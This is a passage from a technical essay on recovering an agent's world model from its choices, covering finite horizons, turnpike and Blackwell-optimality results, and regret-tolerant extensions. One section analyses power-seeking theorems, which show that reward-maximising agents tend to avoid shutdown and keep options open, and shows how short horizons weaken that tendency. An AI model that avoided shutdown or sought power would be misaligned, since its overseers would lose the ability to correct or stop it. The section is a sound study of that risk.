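The absolute error bound shrinks as $p$ approaches zero, but it grows relative to $p$. For a transition that happens once in 1,000 attempts, with $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.0047, nearly five times the transition's probability.

With 49 trials, an optimal agent bets on "none of them work" rather than "at least one works" whenever $p$ is below about 0.014. It therefore places the same bets for $p = 0.01$, $p = 0.001$ and a transition that never happens, and the observer estimates all three as zero. Bets of this kind can distinguish $p = 0.001$ from zero only with at least 693 trials, which requires a depth of at least 1,387. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with some regret or limited depth need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions.

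That conclusion fits the bets in the proof better than it fits the full premise, which covers every goal up to depth $n$, including goals that hardly ever succeed. Suppose the agent must choose between a single try at the one-in-1,000 transition and eleven successes in a row at a transition with probability one half. This goal has a depth of only 23. The eleven successes have a probability of about 0.0005, roughly half that of the single try. An agent that treats the rare transition as impossible chooses the eleven successes, so it has a regret of 0.51 and fails the premise for $\delta = 0.1$.

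Still, hardly anyone would test an agent on goals that the best possible agent achieves once in 1,000 attempts. An agent that has shown competence only on goals with a decent chance of success may well have no information about rare transitions, some of which could be accidents.

When a transition always or never happens, the factor $p(1-p)$ is zero, and so is the error. If the transition never happens, any agent with $\delta$ below 1 bets on "none" from the start, and the estimate is exactly zero. But unless the observer already knows that the environment is deterministic, an estimate of zero could also come from a transition with a small probability.

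### Why immediate outcomes are not enough

At $n = 1$ the formula divides by zero, so it gives no bound, and no better proof could supply one. The theorem on single-step goals shows that even if an agent is optimal for all goals about the next state (Richens and colleagues call such an agent myopic), its policy puts no bound on any transition probability.

The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every policy is optimal for goals about the next state, whatever the probabilities are. Any policy the observer sees would therefore be optimal whether the probability in question is 0, 1 or any value between.

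This is compatible with the theorem that an optimal policy carries a definite number of bits about its environment. If an agent prefers action 1 to action 2 as a way of reaching some state, an observer learns one bit, that $p_1 \ge p_2$, but either probability on its own could still be anything from 0 to 1. A myopic agent's choices show only how actions rank relative to each other, not where they fall on a fixed scale.

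The bets let us compare probabilities because the agent's first move only signals its choice, and both options then concern the same later action. A single trial, at depth three, is enough to compare $p$ with $1-p$, since an optimal agent's choice shows which is larger. A myopic agent lacks this separation between placing the bet and carrying it out, but a few extra steps provide it.

The myopic theorem also depends on the observer seeing only which actions the agent chooses. If the agent also states its estimated chance of success for each action, then its estimate for the goal "be in $s'$ next" is an estimate of the transition probability, so one-step goals are enough to recover a world model.

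### An experiment with agents that break the premise

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, retraining ten times at each length on fresh data. They then recovered a world model from each agent's answers to a simpler set of bets, each comparing a run of successes with a run of failures of the same transition.

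The table shows the mean error of the recovered probabilities for three amounts of training, with goals of increasing depth.

| Depth setting | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

For a given agent, deeper goals soon stop reducing the error, and the remaining error depends on how much the agent was trained. Richens and colleagues also measured the greatest goal depth at which each agent's average regret stayed within 0.04. This depth was greater for better-trained agents, and the error fell roughly as the depth to the power $-1/2$, the same rate as in the theorem.

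Every agent failed some goals completely, with a regret of 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. But an agent can have a regret near 1 even when its world model is accurate. Suppose a transition has probability 0.5 and the agent estimates it at 0.52. Given a choice between aiming for 100 successes in a row and 90 failures in a row, it chooses the successes, which are about 1,000 times less likely. Its regret is 0.999, although its estimate is off by only 0.02 and neither run would happen in practice. The bets in the main proof avoid this problem because the probabilities of their two alternatives add up to 1, so the better one is always at least one half.

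The more serious limitation is that the agents were model-based. Each one learned a model from its training data and planned with it, so there was certain to be a model to recover. The experiment does show that the procedure can recover a model from the agents' choices alone. But most of the remaining error probably comes from the agents' own models. With 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting outcomes over 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03, which is close to the error in the recovered models.

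Richens and colleagues describe a variant of the theorem that helps explain why the recovery worked. If an agent is competent by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model with the same error bound, whether or not the model is accurate. The agents in the experiment did not meet the original premise, but they came close to meeting this one because they planned well with slightly wrong models.

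### A model in the policy

Letcher, Richens and colleagues studied agents that have no explicit world model. These agents learn only values, which estimate how much future reward each action leads to for each goal. Letcher and colleagues search for the transition model that best fits these values. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, they trained agents to reach just four positions. The agents' values were rather inaccurate, but the recovered model was very accurate. Policies trained entirely inside the recovered model were close to optimal on new goals, including target speeds for the joints, even though the original agents' rewards had depended only on position.

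This is better evidence that training an agent on goals can give it a usable world model, even if nobody designed it to have one. But the method requires access to the agent's values, which contain much more information than its choices. Reacher is also deterministic, and the only random environments Letcher and colleagues tested were small grid worlds.

In both studies the researchers extracted the model, and in the Reacher study they also did the planning. Neither study shows that a model-free agent plans with what its values or choices encode. Richens and colleagues do not claim that it does, or that the agent in any deeper sense knows what its policy encodes. An agent may also have a good model but plan with it so badly that its choices do not reveal the model.

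They conclude that no model-free training method can produce a general agent while avoiding the difficulty of learning how the world works. This follows from the theorem if "general" means meeting the competence premise. The theorem also implies that no agent can be reliably competent at deep goals where nobody can learn an accurate model. They also suggest that people could extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans, which would help in domains that people cannot model themselves. But the agent would have to accept goals in this formal language and respond competently to a very large number of them.

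Even a perfect set of transition probabilities leaves out some causal knowledge. Suppose the state records whether a machine is hot and whether its fan is noisy. The transition probabilities do not show which one causes the other. An agent can pursue goals with its usual actions without knowing this, but it needs to know if it has to cope with somebody else replacing the fan. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

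## What changes when the agent has a fixed number of time steps?

Goal depth limits how many things an agent must do, but not how long they take. For example, say an agent is on a ladder with ten rungs. Each time it tries to climb, it moves up one rung with probability 0.1 and otherwise drops to the lowest rung. From the top, it can jump down. The goal "eventually be on the top rung" has a depth of one, the smallest possible, but an agent that starts at the bottom needs 1.1 billion steps on average to reach it. Its chance of getting there within 1,000 steps is less than one in a million.

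The bets of Richens and colleagues rely on unlimited time because the agent must return to the same state before every trial. It takes the route most likely to get it there and tries again after every failure, which is certain to work only if it has unlimited attempts. With a deadline, the agent may run out of time, and the outcome of a bet depends on how fast it returns as well as on the transition being tested.

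### How many trials fit into an episode

Suppose the agent can try a transition about once every $\tau$ steps. An episode of $H$ steps then has room for about $H/\tau$ trials, and putting that number into the finite-depth bound gives

$$|\hat p - p| \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,\tau}{H(1-\delta)}}.$$

This is an illustration, not a theorem. With $H = 1000$, $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$, the error is about 0.035 for $\tau = 5$ and 0.11 for $\tau = 50$. Reducing the error for $\tau = 50$ to 0.01 would take an episode of 125,000 steps.

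The value of $\tau$ depends on the agent as well as on the world. In the row of five squares with $p_R = 0.8$ and $p_L = 0.6$, an agent that sees where it is can try moving right from the middle square every 2.3 steps on average, while one that moves at random needs 6. Without a deadline, both complete any number of trials with probability 1, but in a fixed episode the random mover completes fewer than half as many. Cifuentes uses random movement to prove the theorem for partly hidden worlds, so a time penalty might overturn it.

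The estimate isn't a theorem because a deadline can change which bet is better. Suppose instead that $p_L$ is 1, so the agent needs exactly one step to return to the middle after a successful move right. After a failed move it is already there, so successes take twice as long as failures. With unlimited time and ten trials, an optimal agent still prefers "more than 7 work" (0.68) to "at most 7 work" (0.32). If it must finish the trials within 17 steps of starting the first, most of the runs with more than 7 successes take too long. The probability of the first bet falls to 0.24 while the second stays at 0.32, so an optimal agent now prefers the second. An observer who ignored the deadline would estimate $p_R$ as 0.7 instead of 0.8. An observer who knew the deadline and the return times could correct for this, but that requires knowing part of the world model in advance.

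If the agent cannot reach a state within $H$ steps, its performance does not depend on what happens there. Two environments that differ only in such states give every policy the same chance of success at every $H$-step task, so we cannot tell them apart even from perfect performance on all those tasks.

### What short episodes can never reveal

There is also a limit on how precisely an agent must know the states it does reach. Suppose two environments have the same states and actions, and for every state and action their next-state distributions differ by at most $\eta$ in total variation, meaning that the probabilities they give to any set of next states differ by at most $\eta$.

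Suppose the same policy runs in both environments, with the random draws matched as closely as possible. The runs stay identical until a draw comes out differently, which happens with probability at most $\eta$ at each step and so at most $\eta H$ over the episode. The chance of any event within $H$ steps therefore differs by at most $\eta H$ between the two environments.

Let $\pi$ be optimal in the first environment. Moving it to the second lowers its chance of success by at most $\eta H$. The best policy for the second environment does no better than $\pi$ in the first, and the move raises its chance by at most $\eta H$. So in the second environment $\pi$ is at most $2\eta H$ short of the best. If the tolerance $\delta$ is an additive shortfall, $\pi$ passes in both environments whenever

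$$\eta \le \frac{\delta}{2H}.$$

More episodes or a wider range of goals do not yield a finer model, because the argument covers every goal decided within $H$ steps. A cleverer proof could not extract one from this premise either.

For $H = 1000$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is 1 in 20,000. An agent can therefore meet the premise while treating a fatal accident that happens once in 20,000 steps as impossible. Over one episode, the accident lowers its chance of success by at most 5 percentage points. If the same agent then runs for 100,000 steps without a reset and does nothing to avoid the accident, the chance that the accident happens is 99.3%.

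For probabilities near one half, the limit is much coarser, about $\delta/(2\sqrt H)$, because changing the bias of a fair coin by $\eta$ shifts the chance of any event in $H$ tosses by at most about $\eta\sqrt H$. With the same $H$ and $\delta$, the limit is 0.0016.

Measuring regret as a fraction of the best possible success probability is a stricter standard. If the best agent succeeds at every goal with probability at least $v$, the limit becomes $\delta v/(2H)$, which is close to zero if the family includes goals that even the best agent rarely achieves.

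### When a long run resembles an endless one

Turnpike theorems give conditions under which a long finite run is nearly the same as an infinite one, and under those conditions many results about infinite time are still useful. The economist Paul Samuelson and his co-authors chose the name in their work on economic growth. They compared the best growth path to a car journey, where joining the motorway is worthwhile between distant towns, even if it adds some distance at both ends, but may not be between nearby ones.

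Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, prove a version for linear systems that the controller can steer from any state to any other. The cost must grow with the squared distance of both the state and the control from chosen values. Let $\bar x$ be the best state to stay in permanently. On a run of length $T$, the distance of the optimal path from $\bar x$ at time $t$ is at most a constant times

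$$e^{-\nu t} + e^{-\nu(T-t)},$$

where neither the constant nor $\nu$ depends on $T$, provided that $T$ is long enough. The first term describes the approach and the second the departure. For nonlinear systems their general result is only local.

The heated room, $x' = -x + u + d$, shows the effect. Let $d = 4$, so that the room is four degrees too warm without cooling, and let the cost per hour be $3x^2 + u^2$. The best constant temperature is then one degree too warm, because further cooling would cost more than it is worth. If the room starts at four degrees and may end at any temperature, the optimal path on a long run is very nearly

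$$x(t) = 1 + 3e^{-2t} + e^{-2(T-t)}.$$

Whether the run lasts ten hours or ten thousand, the temperature stays within about 0.01 degrees of its steady value from three hours after the start until a little over two hours before the end. Near the end, the controller reduces the cooling because the benefit would come too late, and the room warms to two degrees. On a two-hour run, the temperature stays at least 0.47 degrees from the steady value. Even the long run doesn't achieve the exactly zero error that the internal model principle requires.

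A more general condition is strict dissipativity. Roughly, each step away from the steady state must cost a definite amount more than a step there, after adjusting for anything the system has stored up. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020) explains that this condition yields a turnpike if the system can also reach the steady state at a limited cost. The total extra cost of the best path then has a bound that does not depend on $T$, so the path can spend only a limited number of steps far from the steady state.

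The same count works for imperfect agents if their total cost can exceed the optimum only by a fixed amount. Such an agent can spend only a fixed number of additional steps away from the turnpike. If the allowed excess is instead a percentage of the total, it grows with $T$, and the agent may spend a constant share of even the longest run away from the turnpike.

For an agent with finitely many states and actions, the turnpike is a set of decisions. *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) first gives the classical theorem for discounted rewards. There is a number $K$ such that, whenever at least $K$ steps remain, every action that is optimal for the finite run is also optimal for the endless one. This holds whatever reward the agent gets for its final state. The proof compares the error from planning only $k$ steps ahead with $\Delta$, the smallest gap in any state between the long-run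 values of the best action and the next best. The error shrinks by a factor $\gamma$ with each additional step, and once it is below $\Delta/2$, an inferior action can no longer look best.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the error is at most $100 \times 0.99^k$. About 760 steps are enough if $\Delta = 0.1$, and about 1,220 if $\Delta = 0.001$. An agent in a 10,000-step episode therefore acts like one with no time limit for most of the episode, but in a 500-step episode the theorem may not cover any decisions.

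Without discounting, Piunovskiy also requires that the value of one more step become the same from every state as the run gets longer. This holds, for instance, if some state can be reached from every other in the same number of steps, whatever decisions the agent makes.

The condition can fail in periodic worlds. Suppose an agent can wait, for a reward of 0.5 per step, or spend one step boarding a shuttle that then gives rewards of 2 and 0 on alternate steps, starting with 2. The shuttle gives twice as much reward per step in the long run. But if the number of remaining steps is odd, the agent does best to wait once and then board, because it still gets the same total reward from the shuttle. So an optimal agent begins by waiting on a run of 1,000,001 steps but boards at once on a run of 1,000,000, and its first decision keeps alternating in this way as runs get longer.

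### Blackwell optimality and a very long horizon

Discounting is another way to get from finite to infinite time. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor $\gamma$ close enough to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives a short proof that such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. The value of any fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, so the values of two policies are either equal for every $\gamma$ or equal at only finitely many points. Since there are finitely many policies to compare, there is a last crossing point below 1, after which their ranking never changes.

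In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ chooses between a reward of 1 now and two delayed options worth $6\gamma - 8\gamma^2$ and $\tfrac83\gamma - \tfrac{16}{9}\gamma^2$. At $\gamma = 0.3$ the first delayed option is best, worth 1.08. At $\gamma = 0.75$ the second ties with the immediate reward. Above 0.75 only the immediate reward is optimal, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.76 makes the same choice as one with 0.9999. Grand-Clément and Petrik call this threshold the Blackwell discount factor.

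Without finiteness, there may be no policy that is optimal for all discount factors $\gamma$ near 1. For example, suppose an agent can pick any whole number $w$ and then receives $1 - 1/w$ after $w$ steps. The best $w$ is about 10 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 100 at $\gamma = 0.9999$, and it grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The threshold can be extremely close to 1 even in small finite worlds. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) constructs a family of examples that includes the ladder with payments added. An agent on the lowest rung can stay there for nothing or pay 1 to try to climb. If it reaches the top, it stays there and earns 1 per step forever. An attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching the top, so it is worthwhile only if the agent would then earn for more than a billion steps.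 An undiscounted agent with no deadline should climb. A discounted agent should climb only if its discount factor is above about $1 - 10^{-9}$, and an undiscounted agent with a deadline should climb only if more than a billion steps remain. The turnpike theorem applies here too, but with a $K$ of about a billion.

The horizon is so long because transitions are random. For ten states, rewards of $-1$, 0 or 1, and transition probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, the general bound of Allamigeon and colleagues guarantees only that a discount factor within about $5 \times 10^{-13}$ of 1 is close enough. If every transition is certain, the same bound guarantees that a discount factor of 0.9995 is close enough.

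The ladder example also shows that a longer horizon doesn't always make an agent's choices more informative. Suppose the chance of getting up each rung is an unknown $p$. An optimal agent with 1,000 steps tries to climb if $p$ is above 0.46, and one with a million steps tries if $p$ is above 0.22. An agent with no time limit that cares only about its average reward tries whenever $p$ is above zero, so an observer who sees it try learns only that the top is reachable.

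### Do agents need a long horizon to seek power?

The power-seeking theorems are a well-known case in AI safety where the horizon matters. Unlike most selection theorems, they derive a tendency in behaviour rather than an internal part of the agent. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions in a given environment. To define "most", they take any reward function, shuffle its values among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each action.

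One group of their results holds for every discount factor. If the possibilities after one action include a copy of everything possible after another, the first action is optimal at least as often as the second. The copy has to match step for step, so a delay can break the match. Another result compares the sets of final states (or cycles) in which the agent can end up, and doesn't require a step-for-step match. It shows that agents tend to head for the larger set, but it assumes that they maximise average reward over infinite time. Being switched off leaves only one final state, so for most reward functions such an agent does better to avoid shutdown.

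A small example shows how a deadline weakens this tendency. An agent stands in front of two doors. One leads straight into a room where it stays for good. The other leads into a corridor $k$ steps long, at the end of which the agent picks one of three rooms and stays there. Each state has its own reward per step, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Over infinite time only the final rooms matter, and the best of the four is behind the corridor with probability 3/4. With a horizon of $H \ge k$ steps, the probability that the corridor is the better choice is

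$$\frac34 - \frac{k}{4H}.$$

For a corridor of 100 steps, this probability is 0.725 at $H = 1000$, 0.625 at $H = 200$ and 0.5 at $H = 100$, where the preference disappears. With discounting, the probability is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\gamma^k$, which for the same corridor is 0.59 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.73 at $\gamma = 0.999$. An agent with a short horizon may therefore have no general reason to pursue options that take a long time to reach, though nearby options can still attract it.

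*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops optimality and requires only that the decision procedure be retargetable. Roughly, this means that whenever the procedure favours the smaller set of outcomes, a suitable change to its parameters, such as swapping the rewards of two outcomes, makes it favour the larger set. For example, suppose an agent picks at random among the final rooms it finds good enough. Whenever it prefers the single room, swapping that room's reward with the reward of any of the other three would send it down the corridor. The agent therefore prefers the corridor under at least three times as many reward assignments as it prefers the single room, even though it is far from optimal.

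This premise is much more realistic for trained agents and doesn't involve infinite time, but it requires that distant rewards affect the agent's choice. If the corridor is 100 steps long and the agent plans only 50 steps ahead, shuffling the rewards among the three rooms behind the corridor, or replacing them with higher ones, doesn't change which door it picks.

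## Must the agent succeed at every task, or is success on average enough?

A competence premise also sets which tasks the agent must be good at. The recovery theorem of Richens and colleagues requires the same $\delta$ on every goal up to depth $n$. Lu and colleagues show that an imperfect deterministic agent with no memory can meet that premise only up to some finite depth, so it never reaches the limit in which the recovered model becomes exact.

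### A small shortfall, repeated

The proof takes a goal on which the agent falls short and builds a deeper one from it, which is to achieve the first goal, return to the start, achieve it again, and so on for $N$ rounds. If the agent acts the same way in every round, a shortfall of $\delta_0$ on the first goal leaves at most $(1-\delta_0)^N$ of the best possible chance, so the regret exceeds $\delta$ once

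$$N > \frac{\ln(1-\delta)}{\ln(1-\delta_0)}.$$

As a result, greater depth can eventually loosen the recovery bound. If an agent falls 1% short on a goal with two sub-goals, its worst regret at depth $n$ is at least about $1 - 0.99^{n/2}$. With $\delta$ set to this value and a transition probability of 0.5, the bound falls to 0.083 at a depth of about 200 and then rises again. By depth 2,000 it is above 1, so it no longer constrains a probability.

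The proof has a gap. It assumes that an agent that is poor at one goal will not be perfect at every longer goal that contains it. In principle it could be, because it receives the goal as an input, but the assumption seems fair for most trained agents. More importantly, the result covers only agents with no memory of what they have already done. In the row of five squares, such an agent cannot visit the left end and then the right end, because it makes the same move every time it stands on the middle square, so its regret is 1 at depth two. The recovery theorem allows agents with memory, and for them the multiplication argument holds only if the shortfall recurs in every round.

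However, the recovery procedure doesn't require competence on every goal. It uses only the bets about each transition, so an agent can fail badly at other goals without making the estimate less accurate. The agents that Richens and colleagues tested had a regret of 1 on some goals, but the models recovered from them were still fairly accurate. Three papers from 2026 weaken the premise in different ways.

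### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu and colleagues treat an agent as a specialist that knows some parts of its world well and others hardly at all. They require competence only on bets about the transition in question. As before, a trial is one attempt at the transition, and a bet with $m$ trials has depth $2m+1$. The earlier bets compared "at most $k$ successes" with "more than $k$". The new ones compare exactly $r$ successes with exactly $r+1$. If the transition has probability $p$, the ratio of the two chances is

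$$\frac{P(r+1)}{P(r)} = \frac{m-r}{r+1}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p},$$

so $r+1$ is the better bet whenever $p$ is above $(r+1)/(m+1)$. These thresholds are evenly spaced. With ten trials and $p = 0.8$, an optimal agent prefers 8 successes to 7 and also prefers 8 to 9, so $p$ must be between 8/11 and 9/11, or 0.727 and 0.818. If the agent's regret may be as high as 0.1, the range widens to between 0.706 and 0.833.

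For $\delta$ below 1/2, the theorem gives

$$|\hat p - p| \le \frac{1}{2(m+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p).$$

The first term shrinks as $1/m$, faster than the $1/\sqrt m$ of the earlier formula, but the second term does not shrink. An agent with $\delta = 0.1$ may treat two bets as tied if their chances are within 10% of each other. At $p = 0.5$, this is true of neighbouring counts between about 47% and 53% of the trials, however many trials there are. For these values, the new bound is therefore better at 100 trials (0.037 against 0.053) but worse at 1,000 (0.032 against 0.017). The algebra of the final step requires $\delta$ to be below 1/2, but the ranges themselves are valid for any $\delta$ below 1.

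The certification algorithm goes through $r = 0, 1, \ldots, m-1$ and records which bet the agent's opening move selects. Each choice puts an upper or a lower limit on $p$, given the tolerance $\delta$, and the algorithm keeps the tightest limit of each kind. It then checks whether the true value of $p$ lies between them. If it does, and the agent switched from the higher count to the lower one somewhere, the algorithm certifies the transition and estimates $p$ from the switching point. Otherwise it does neither. For transitions that always or never happen, it uses the older bets.

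The algorithm needs the true transition probability, or a very good estimate from a simulator or logged data. This limits the theorem's usefulness, because an evaluator who knows $p$ can find the agent's error by subtraction and has little use for a bound on it. The certificate shows that the agent's choices fit this transition, so it is informative about the agent rather than the world. Lu and colleagues present it as an audit to run in a trusted testbed, and they leave certification without the true probability to future work. The algorithm also looks only at opening moves, so it does not check that the agent completes the trials.

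Without any reference, an observer can go wrong by assuming the agent is more competent than it is. The agent discussed earlier always tries left, even though $p_R = 0.8$ and $p_L = 0.6$. An observer who assumes it is optimal must conclude that $p_L$ is at least as large as $p_R$, and any model with that property is off by at least 0.1 on at least one of the two probabilities.

The lower bound of Lu and colleagues generalises this. Suppose the agent's regret is above $\delta'$ on a goal that the best agent achieves within $H$ steps with probability $V$, and the observer assumes a regret of at most $\delta < \delta'$. Any model that makes the assumption true must then differ from the real world, in the outcome probabilities of some action in some state, by more than

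$$\frac{(\delta'-\delta)\,V}{(2-\delta)\,H}.$$

The reason is that small changes to a model have only a small effect on success within $H$ steps, which also limited what short episodes can reveal. A large gap in competence therefore requires a large enough change to the model. For $\delta' = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$, $V = 0.9$ and $H = 100$, the change must be at least 0.0019. Lu and colleagues go further and conclude that no method based on behaviour alone can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than $1/n$. This conclusion is harder to accept, because the result concerns agents that fail the premise, and its proof leaves out goals with no deadline.

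### A bound of 0.67%

To test the method, Lu and colleagues generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Ten agents each built a model from 4,000 steps of random behaviour and used it to plan. With $\delta = 0.01$ and 100 trials, Lu and colleagues report an upper bound of 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the earlier formula.

The new bound improves on the earlier one by less than the paper's table suggests. In the table, the gap between bound and measured error is 5.31% for the earlier bound and 0.35% for the new one, so the earlier bound must have been about 5.6%. The formula cannot give a value that high for 100 trials, whatever $p$ is, so the calculation must have used a depth of 100, although 100 trials have a depth of 201. At equal depth the earlier bound would be about 4%, still roughly six times the new one. Much of the remaining difference comes from Chebyshev's inequality.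 With exact binomial probabilities, the older bets could be used to locate $p$ to within about 1% for an agent this close to optimal.

Only 7.3% of the transitions passed at this setting, compared with 29.2% at $\delta = 0.1$. Certified transitions had much smaller errors than the rest, but they had to, because the algorithm certifies a transition only if its true probability lies in a narrow range around the agent's implied estimate. In an Atari-based test at $\delta = 0.01$, the mean error rose from 2.8% with 10 trials to 5.3% with 100, where the theorem's bound is below 0.8%. This conflicts with the theorem unless the average includes uncertified transitions.

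A maze experiment by Lu and colleagues is more useful because it tested plans. They put a key and a door at certified transitions in a 625-square maze, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but on the way to the pen and paper it kept walking into walls and going in loops. This suggests that certificates can predict where an agent's plans will work, at least for an agent that plans with an explicit model.

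### Why a coin toss sets the limit at one half

The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers only deterministic policies, but many trained agents choose actions partly at random. Cifuentes extends it to agents that randomise, if $\delta$ is below 1/2.

The condition rules out an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its bet. This agent picks the better bet half the time, so its chance of success is at least half the best possible and its regret is never above 1/2, even though it knows nothing about the transition. At $\delta = 1/2$ the premise would therefore admit this agent, and no observer could learn $p$ from its choices. A deterministic agent cannot limit its regret this way, because it has to commit to one bet, and its regret is 1 if that bet is impossible.

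Below 1/2, the premise forces the agent to lean the right way on lopsided bets. If the better bet succeeds with probability $\tfrac12 + g$, an agent with regret $\delta$ must choose it more than half the time whenever

$$g > \frac{\delta}{2(1-\delta)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, this applies once the better bet has a chance above 0.556. For $\delta = 0.4$, it applies only above 0.833. The observer looks for the highest $k$ at which the agent bets on "more than $k$" at least half the time, and uses $k/m$ as the estimate. With $L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$, the error is at most

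$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac1m.$$

At 100 trials and $p = 0.5$, this is 0.079 for $\delta = 0.1$, 0.12 for $\delta = 0.4$ and 0.18 for $\delta = 0.49$. Because $L$ is a logarithm, the guarantee worsens slowly until $\delta$ is almost 1/2. So randomising makes the recovered model less precise, but a competent agent must still learn about its world.

### Goals with only two alternatives

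The earlier bets are short in English but long in the formal language of goals. "At most 7 of 10 trials succeed" must be written as a list of every order in which that can happen, and the two sides of the bet together contain 1,024 sequences. With 100 trials, they contain about $10^{30}$. Cifuentes replaces these bets with goals that offer just two sequences, a run of $r$ successes or a run of $s$ failures. An optimal agent chooses the run of successes if $p^r$ is greater than $(1-p)^s$.

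Suppose $p = 0.2$. The chance of one success is 0.2, the chance of seven failures in a row is 0.21, and the chance of eight is 0.17. An optimal agent therefore prefers seven failures to one success, but prefers one success to eight failures. From these two choices, an observer can infer that $p$ is between 0.188 and 0.203. Longer runs narrow this range, because the ratio $r/s$ at which the agent switches determines $\ln(1-p)/\ln p$, and therefore $p$.

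For a deterministic optimal agent, the error after $m$ trials is at most about $2\ln(m+1)/m$. The logarithm comes from rare transitions, where a small error in the ratio corresponds to a larger error in $p$. The bound is 0.09 at 100 trials and 0.0018 at 10,000. The earlier formula gives up to 0.05 and 0.005, so the new bound is an improvement only for very deep goals. With regret allowed, the rate is still $\log m/m$, with constants several times larger. Cifuentes assumes $\delta$ below 1/2 here too, but only to simplify the proof.

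The main gain is that the agent must be good at fewer goals. The number of all goals up to a given depth is doubly exponential in the depth, the number with two alternatives is singly exponential, and the number used in the proof grows only linearly. But some of these goals are very demanding. At $p = 0.5$, a run of 100 successes has a chance of about $10^{-30}$. As with the earlier choice between 100 successes and 90 failures, a slightly wrong estimate of $p$ can then lead to a regret of nearly 1. The faster rate is possible because the premise already rules out agents with such high regret.

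### When only the average regret is small

Nayebi drops the requirement that the agent meet a tolerance on each bet and assumes only that its average regret is small. The agent may also randomise. The proof relies on a short lemma about a choice between two bets.

Let the better bet succeed with probability $u$ and the worse one with probability $v$, and let the agent choose the worse one with probability $w$. Its chance of success is $u - w(u-v)$, so its regret is

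$$\delta = 1 - \frac{u - w(u-v)}{u} = w\,\frac{u-v}{u}.$$

In the "at most $k$ or more than $k$" bets, the two chances add up to 1, so they can be written as $\tfrac12 + g$ and $\tfrac12 - g$, where $g$ is the margin. Substituting these and solving for $w$ gives

$$w = \delta\,\frac{1+2g}{4g}.$$

If the chances are 75% and 25%, the margin is 0.25, and an agent with a regret of 0.05 chooses the worse bet with probability 0.075. If they are 51% and 49%, even an agent that always chooses the worse bet has a regret of only 0.04. Low regret therefore limits how often the agent chooses the worse bet when the chances are far apart, but not when they are nearly equal.

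To estimate $p$, the observer adds up the agent's probabilities of betting on "more than $k$" for all $k$ from 0 to $m$, subtracts one half and divides by $m$. For an optimal agent, the sum simply counts the values of $k$ below the median number of successes. Any probability that the agent puts on a worse bet shifts the sum by at most that amount. The lemma limits the total shift from bets with a margin of at least $g$. The near-ties have no such limit, but there are few of them, since they occur only when $k$ is within a certain number of standard deviations of $mp$. Averaged over all transitions, the error is then at most

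$$\sqrt{\frac{1+2g}{1-2g}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt m} + \frac{1+2g}{4g}\,\bar\delta + O\!\left(\frac1m\right),$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average regret. The analyst can choose any $g$ between 0 and 1/2. With 100 trials, an average regret of 0.05 and $g = 0.25$, the first term is 0.173 and the second is 0.075, so the mean error is at most about 0.25. The terms of order $1/m$ can add another 0.04. Choosing $g = 0.2$ instead lowers the sum only to 0.24.

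As $m$ grows, the first term vanishes, but the second stays above $\bar\delta$ for every choice of $g$. No better proof could remove this floor. Suppose an agent bets perfectly on 90% of transitions, while the other 10% all have probability 0.5 and the agent always bets on "more than $k$" for them. It is then wrong on those transitions for about half the values of $k$, with regret near 1 each time, so its average regret over all transitions is about 0.05. The observer estimates the probability of each of those transitions as 1, which is off by 0.5, so the mean error over all transitions is also 0.05, however deep the goals are. An agent can thus have small average regret while knowing nothing about particular transitions, one of which might be the most important accident.

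### What the average is taken over

The choice of distribution matters even more than this example suggests. Nayebi's theorem gives equal weight to every combination of state, action and next state, including next states that cannot occur. After any action, the probabilities of the next states sum to 1, so in a world with 20 states they average 0.05. An observer who estimated every probability as zero would have a mean error of 0.05 without consulting the agent.

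The premise is just as easy to meet in such a world. An agent can always bet on "at most $k$" and then move at random. With no deadline, it eventually completes every trial. Its bets are wrong only when $k$ is below the median, which is true of roughly a fraction $p$ of the values, and its average regret is below 0.05. So in a world with 20 states, an average regret of 0.05 requires no knowledge of the world. In any world with more than four states, a guaranteed mean error of 0.25 is worse than the error from always guessing zero.

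This weakness is easy to repair because the proof bounds the error for each transition before averaging. An evaluator can average over only the transitions that matter, such as those with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, where guessing zero does badly. For a similar purpose, Nayebi's theorems for partly hidden worlds require each of the two answers to be clearly right on a reasonable share of the tests.

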